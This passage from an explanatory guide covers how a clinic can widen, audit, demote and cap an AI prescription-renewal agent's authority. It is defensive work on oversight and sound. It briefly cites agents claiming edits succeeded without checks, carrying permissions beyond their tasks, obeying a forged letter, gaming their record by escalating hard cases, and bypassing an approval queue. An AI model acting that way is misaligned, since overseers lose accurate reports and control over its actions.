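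Two changes address earlier criticism. Nolla met with the Medical Licensing Board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state has also set up a network of outside evaluators to check whether products perform as companies report. For Doctronic, that checking began only after months of operation, when ten volunteer clinicians started reviewing results.

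Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes any continuation as a new decision. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients. If "completed by the AI" means the same as "filled", at most two medication groups could have reached 250 renewals by September, because there were fewer than 600 in total. For all other groups, the new rule would still require a physician's approval before each renewal.

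## Changing the agent's authority after release

Utah's agreements set out how supervision loosens as results come in. A clinic also needs rules for tightening supervision again and for deciding when old results no longer apply to its current agent.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's interactions with agents go wrong, describes permissions granted for one purpose that gradually extend to broader activities. In 28 of the 44 cases of this kind, agents carried access from earlier tasks into later ones. For example, a clinic might let its agent read patients' messages to confirm their pharmacy details, and find six months later that the agent is answering questions about doses.

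*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) strictly defines a promotion as any change that allows even one consequential request the old rules would have stopped. By this definition, raising the longest allowed renewal from 30 days to 90 is a promotion and needs evidence, even if it looks like a minor setting.

### A separate level for each skill

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a scheme in which each of an agent's skills has its own level.

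| Level | What the agent may do | The person's role | Renewals in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch people work and produce nothing | Guide the agent | It studies how the pharmacist decides |
| L0, sandbox | Draft work in isolation | Review every draft | Its drafts can't reach the pharmacy |
| L1, draft | Prepare work that is ready to go out | Approve each output | The pharmacist approves each renewal |
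| L2, autonomous | Do the work under continuous monitoring | Step in for exceptions | It sends renewals itself |

The agent can't promote itself. It moves from observing to the sandbox when a person authorises it after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The organisation divides the outputs for one skill into successive windows of equal size and calculates the rate *ρ* for each. The agent moves up a level only if

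(*ρ* now < *ρ* three windows earlier) and (*ρ* now ≤ limit) and (scorer check passed) and (a person has authorised it)

The scorer check applies only if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer. It requires a set share of the outputs in the window to reach a minimum score.

Suppose each window holds 100 renewals and the limit is 2%. If the pharmacist corrected six renewals in the first window, then four, three and one in the next three, the latest rate of 1% is below both the initial 6% and the 2% limit. That is sufficient evidence under the formula, so the promotion needs only a signature. But one correction in 100 is consistent with a true rate of almost 5%, so a clinic should apply the limit to the upper confidence bound and use a much larger window.

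Requiring improvement also excludes some good agents. If the pharmacist corrected nothing three windows ago, the rate can't fall and the agent can't advance. An agent with a steady 1% correction rate would meet this condition only about 35% of the time, by chance. A clinic mainly needs the rate to be low, so it could drop the condition and apply the limit to several windows combined.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend periodically planting errors to test for this. The clinic could widen the agent's permissions only after the pharmacist has detected an adequate share of the planted errors.

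The step from L1 to L2 is also large, because a person approves every output at L1 and none at L2. Utah's agreements include an intermediate stage in which people review actions after the agent takes them, and a clinic should include one too.

The published pilot did not test any of these promotion rules, so evidence that the scheme promotes the right agents at the right time is still missing. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them. After a structured set-up, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topics changed, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step dropped to 0.770. Monitoring only the average could therefore miss a large drop in one skill.

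### Automatic demotion

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a skill loses its level automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet the whole promotion formula again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense that losing a level is easier than regaining it, because an unnecessary demotion takes up reviewing time, while a late one can harm patients.

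At L2, however, people step in only for exceptions, so they make few corrections and the correction rate is not very informative. The demotion rule therefore needs data from a sampled audit.

Chance can cause the rule to demote an agent that hasn't become less accurate, or to keep one that has. Suppose the clinic audits 100 renewals a month and demotes the agent if it finds four or more errors. An agent with a steady error rate of 1% would have about a 2% chance of losing its permission each month and a 20% chance over a year. An agent whose error rate had risen to 5% would keep its permission in about 26% of months, and one whose rate had risen to 3% would keep it in about 65%. The clinic should therefore also add up the errors over several months, which would make smaller increases easier to detect.

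*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests making demotion faster than promotion and adding a cool-down period, so that the agent doesn't switch repeatedly between levels. For renewals, the clinic could demote on the day it finds the fourth error and consider promotion again after three months. It should suspend the permission at once after a single severe error, such as renewing a drug that a specialist had stopped because of a bleed, whatever the error rate.

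Demotion works only if somebody has time for the extra reviews. At 1,000 renewals a month and two minutes each, reviewing every renewal before the agent acts takes about 33 hours a month, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for the audit. If the clinic hasn't set aside this time in advance, the pharmacist will have to rush, and the demotion may add little protection.

The clinic should also test that the demotion takes effect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes building a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit then found ways around it, including scripts that kept running when a required component was missing. The clinic can check by demoting a class, having the agent try to renew a medicine for an invented patient, and confirming that the renewal stays blocked.

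### Approvals, edits and reversals

Jarmak recommends a separate track record for each action class, because hundreds of clean restarts of a computer service do not show that an agent can safely change passwords. For each class, the clinic would calculate:

- approval rate = approved proposals ÷ reviewed proposals
- unmodified approval rate = proposals approved without a change ÷ reviewed proposals
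- modification rate = proposals that a person changed ÷ reviewed proposals

It also needs to know what happened afterwards, most importantly how many approved actions someone later had to reverse. The table gives hypothetical figures for renewals.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Approved | 368 (92%) | 388 (97%) |
| Approved without a change | 320 (80%) | 372 (93%) |
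| Approved after a change | 48 (12%) | 16 (4%) |
| Approved and later reversed | 4 (1.1% of approvals) | 12 (3.1% of approvals) |

The agent's approvals alone would qualify it for promotion in July, but reversals have tripled from four to twelve. A better agent would produce more approvals and fewer reversals, so the likelier explanation is that the pharmacist is now approving renewals that would previously have been corrected or rejected. Jarmak concludes that a rise in both approvals and reversals counts against promotion. The increase in reversals could still be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if nothing had changed. That evidence is too weak to prove a problem but strong enough to delay promotion while the clinic investigates. The gap may also widen, because problems with June's renewals have had less time to appear.

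The approval rate also leaves out the corrections that reviewers make. If the pharmacist approves every renewal but first cuts half of them from a 90-day supply to 30 days, the approval rate is 100%, but an unsupervised agent would send half of the renewals with the wrong supply. The clinic should record what the pharmacist changed each time, because correcting a spelling mistake in a note to the pharmacy is no reason to withhold a promotion.

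Jarmak warns against leaving rejected or expired proposals out of the approval rate. If the pharmacist approves 80 of 100 renewals, rejects ten, and never opens the other ten, the approval rate is 80%. Leaving out the unopened ten would raise it to 89%, even though the agent performed no better.

A practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests promoting an agent at roughly 95% unmodified approvals, but gives no measurement to support this figure. At 95%, a person would still have to change or stop 50 of every 1,000 renewals. The clinic should instead base the threshold on the number of errors it can tolerate in that class.

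An agent's own report of success should not count as evidence that it succeeded. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analysed 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after making edits, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check between the edit and the claim. Many of those edits may have been correct, and a developer may have tested some of them elsewhere, but an agent's claim alone does not show that an edit works. The clinic should count a renewal as successful when the pharmacy's record shows the right drug and dose, and keep the case open for later corrections.

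Jarmak would also test whether reviewers understand the agent before giving it more authority. The clinic could ask the pharmacist to predict what the agent will do when the last kidney test is missing and explain how to recall a renewal already sent. A reviewer who can't answer isn't ready to supervise the agent with fewer checks.

### How large the audit should be

Once renewals go out unreviewed, the sampled audit provides most of the evidence about errors. If the agent takes 1,000 actions of one class a month and a person audits a random 100, the chance of finding at least one error is

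1 − (1 − error rate)¹⁰⁰

This gives 63% if 1% of the actions are wrong and 39% if 0.5% are. The table shows other audit sizes, assuming that the auditor recognises every error and takes two minutes per action.

| Actions audited each month | Reading time | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | If 0.5% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 39% | 22% | 5% |
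| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 10 hours | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | 20 hours | Over 99% | 95% | 45% |

If the auditor misses a fifth of the errors, the chances for an audit of 100 fall to 55% and 33%.

The clinic shouldn't relax its supervision after one month without errors, because an audit of 100 actions that finds none is still consistent with an error rate of up to almost 3%. Six such months add up to 600 audited actions and reduce that limit to about 0.5%, provided the agent didn't change during that time.

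However, accumulating evidence slowly leaves more errors undetected. If the true error rate is 0.5%, about 30 of the 6,000 actions in those six months are wrong, and the audit examines only about three of them. That may be acceptable for routine bookings. For renewals, the clinic could audit 300 in each of the first few months and reduce the number later.

The clinic can also add targeted checks, such as reviewing every renewal for a patient with kidney disease. These find more errors per hour of review, but the clinic should record them separately from the random sample. Mixing the two would make the agent's error rate look higher than it is, and a change in the proportion of targeted checks could look like a change in the agent.

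### Severe errors that are too rare to measure

If one renewal in 10,000 would seriously harm a patient, then at 1,000 renewals a month such an error would occur every ten months on average. A monthly audit of 100 renewals would include one in only 1% of months. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require auditing roughly 30,000 renewals without finding such an error, which would take 25 years at 100 a month.

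Jarmak concludes that a clean local record may never justify wider autonomy for an action whose failures are rare but severe. Such actions belong under a permanent approval floor, meaning that a person always authorises them, regardless of routine successes. In the clinic, dose changes for drugs such as warfarin are an example. The floor adds little work here, since at 20 dose changes a day, reviewing them all takes a physician 40 minutes.

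Physicians also miss errors, so the clinic should keep its fixed blocks on maximum doses and known interactions even when a physician must approve the agent's changes. It should also limit what the agent's account can do. If a physician in a hurry approves a tenfold dose, the software should still refuse it.

### When old results stop counting

An agent's track record is evidence about the system that produced it. Jarmak points out that a new model, new instructions or a new version of the surrounding software reopens the question the record was meant to settle. Chatrath and colleagues, whose READY method determines which cases go to a human, set out three responses, depending on what has changed.

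When only the targets or costs change, the clinic can **recompute** the confidence threshold from the agent's saved answers without running the agent again. For example, those answers are still valid if the clinic raises its reliability target for renewals from 97% to 98%, or if a pharmacist's time becomes more expensive.

The clinic should rescore the agent when the evaluation changes. If it decides that a correct renewal must include an interaction check, it can apply the new rule to saved runs only if they recorded whether the agent made that check. Otherwise it has to run those cases again.

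When the agent, its tools or its patients change materially, the agent should go through the whole qualification again, as if it were a new product.

The clinic can use the saved runs to recompute a candidate threshold, but it still needs fresh cases to validate that threshold.

Other changes are easier to overlook. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists six kinds of change that can make a permission outdated. The table applies them to the clinic.

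| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or stored memory | The vendor installs a new model | Rerun the test before the agent works unreviewed |
| Its tools or access | The agent gains a link to the hospital's records | Rerun, and check which new actions the link makes possible |
| Delegation | The agent starts passing interaction checks to another agent | Test the two together, and give the second only the access it needs |
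| The stage of the task | The agent used to draft replies and now sends them | Treat sending as a new permission |
| The information it trusts | The agent saves instructions from an incoming letter and follows them later | Restrict what it can save, and review its use before risky actions |
| The safeguards | Somebody switches off the block on maximum doses | Suspend the permission until the block works again |

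Allowing an agent to send what it previously only drafted doesn't change the software, so a clinic that retests only after updates would miss the change in authority. The effects of the agent's actions can also change while its list of tools stays the same, because the pharmacy can alter how its system handles a request without renaming anything.

Retesting the agent after each update is practical if the clinic has a set of renewals with known correct answers. The agent can work through several hundred of them overnight. Until the results are in, a person can approve each renewal before the agent issues it. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates so that the clinic knows when to retest.

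Some changes, such as patients getting older or doctors prescribing new drugs, are too gradual to trigger a retest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that permissions last only as long as the agent keeps meeting its performance measures, with automatic revocation when it doesn't. An expiry date is a simpler way to do this. If the clinic's permission for unreviewed renewals lapses every six months, somebody has to look at recent evidence before extending it.

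### Earned autonomy and the fixed ceiling

The 2026 Singapore principles for managing agents hold that an agent should gain autonomy as it demonstrates reliability. The organisation can then relax its approval requirements, and should use performance data to decide when, instead of fixing levels of autonomy in advance. This gives developers a reason to improve their agents and frees reviewers from checking work that rarely needs it.

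Zhang and Zhang accept that agents can earn authority, but only up to a ceiling that no performance record can raise. A person sets the ceiling when granting the permission, and software that the agent can't alter enforces it:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only actions on both lists remain. Suppose the agent has a good record, so the clinic's software proposes letting it move visits, renew blood-pressure tablets and change their doses. If the ceiling excludes dose changes, the agent may do only the first two. Its authority can shrink at any time and can grow within the ceiling when the evidence meets set conditions. A separate list states which changes to the agent do not affect its permission. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent requests no new authority.

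They give two main arguments for the ceiling. A record of successes shows that an agent is competent, but not that it will resist manipulation. After 5,000 correct renewals, an agent could still obey a forged hospital letter that tells it to prescribe an opioid. The agent also helps produce its own record, so treating the record as a security boundary gives the agent partial control over its privileges. This doesn't require bad intent. For example, an agent that escalates every difficult renewal will have an excellent record on the easy ones it keeps, which is poor evidence for letting it handle the difficult ones.

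The ceiling has drawbacks too. Zhang and Zhang concede that choosing it is hard, because a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. Their guarantee holds only if the software checks every consequential action and judges its effects correctly. They have not yet measured how often permissions go stale or how often the scheme would interrupt people needlessly. If an agent turned out to make fewer dosing errors than physicians, a ceiling that nobody revisited would waste physicians' time and could harm patients.

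That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can still issue a new permission with a higher limit. The FDA's 2018 decision on retinal screening is a precedent, since it relied on a separate trial rather than a good record in use.

The two positions are compatible for most of the clinic's work. For bookings, and perhaps for low-risk renewals, a good record can move the agent from review before each action to a sampled audit. The positions conflict over actions such as dose changes, where the earned-autonomy view leaves open that a long clean record could eventually end human approval. A ceiling on the agent's authority is the better rule there, because the clinic's record can't rule out the rare errors that matter most.

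### Calibrated trust or drift

Supervision also changes without any formal decision. As Claude Code's users gain experience, they approve fewer steps and interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. The Decoder wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without one.

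Anthropic's notes include other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. And experienced users are those who chose to stay, so they probably trusted the tool more than those who left did.

Some of the data fit calibrated trust, meaning that people check less because the agent has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the study didn't count the errors that users missed.

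Among business customers, however, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Whatever the cause, harder tasks received less oversight, the opposite of what a clinic would want. The agent partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

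*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall (correlation −0.556). According to the paper, this is more consistent with habituation than with calibrated trust, because people who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. The study can't fully rule out trust, though. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on.

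The approval rate can't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's later announcement of automatic review as the default gives 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the rise could reflect a better agent, less careful users, or both.

Clinics should also be careful about relying on data from coding agents. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A pharmacist who stops approving each renewal and steps in only when something looks wrong may not notice an error until a patient falls ill.

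Planted errors can distinguish between the two explanations, because the number of mistakes stays fixed while the reviewer's habits change. Suppose the pharmacist's average review time falls from two minutes to 40 seconds over a year. If the detection rate stays near 80%, the clinic has saved time without letting more errors reach patients. If it falls to 50% and the agent makes ten errors in 1,000 renewals, the pharmacist misses five of them instead of two. The clinic should then withdraw any permission it granted because of those quick approvals.
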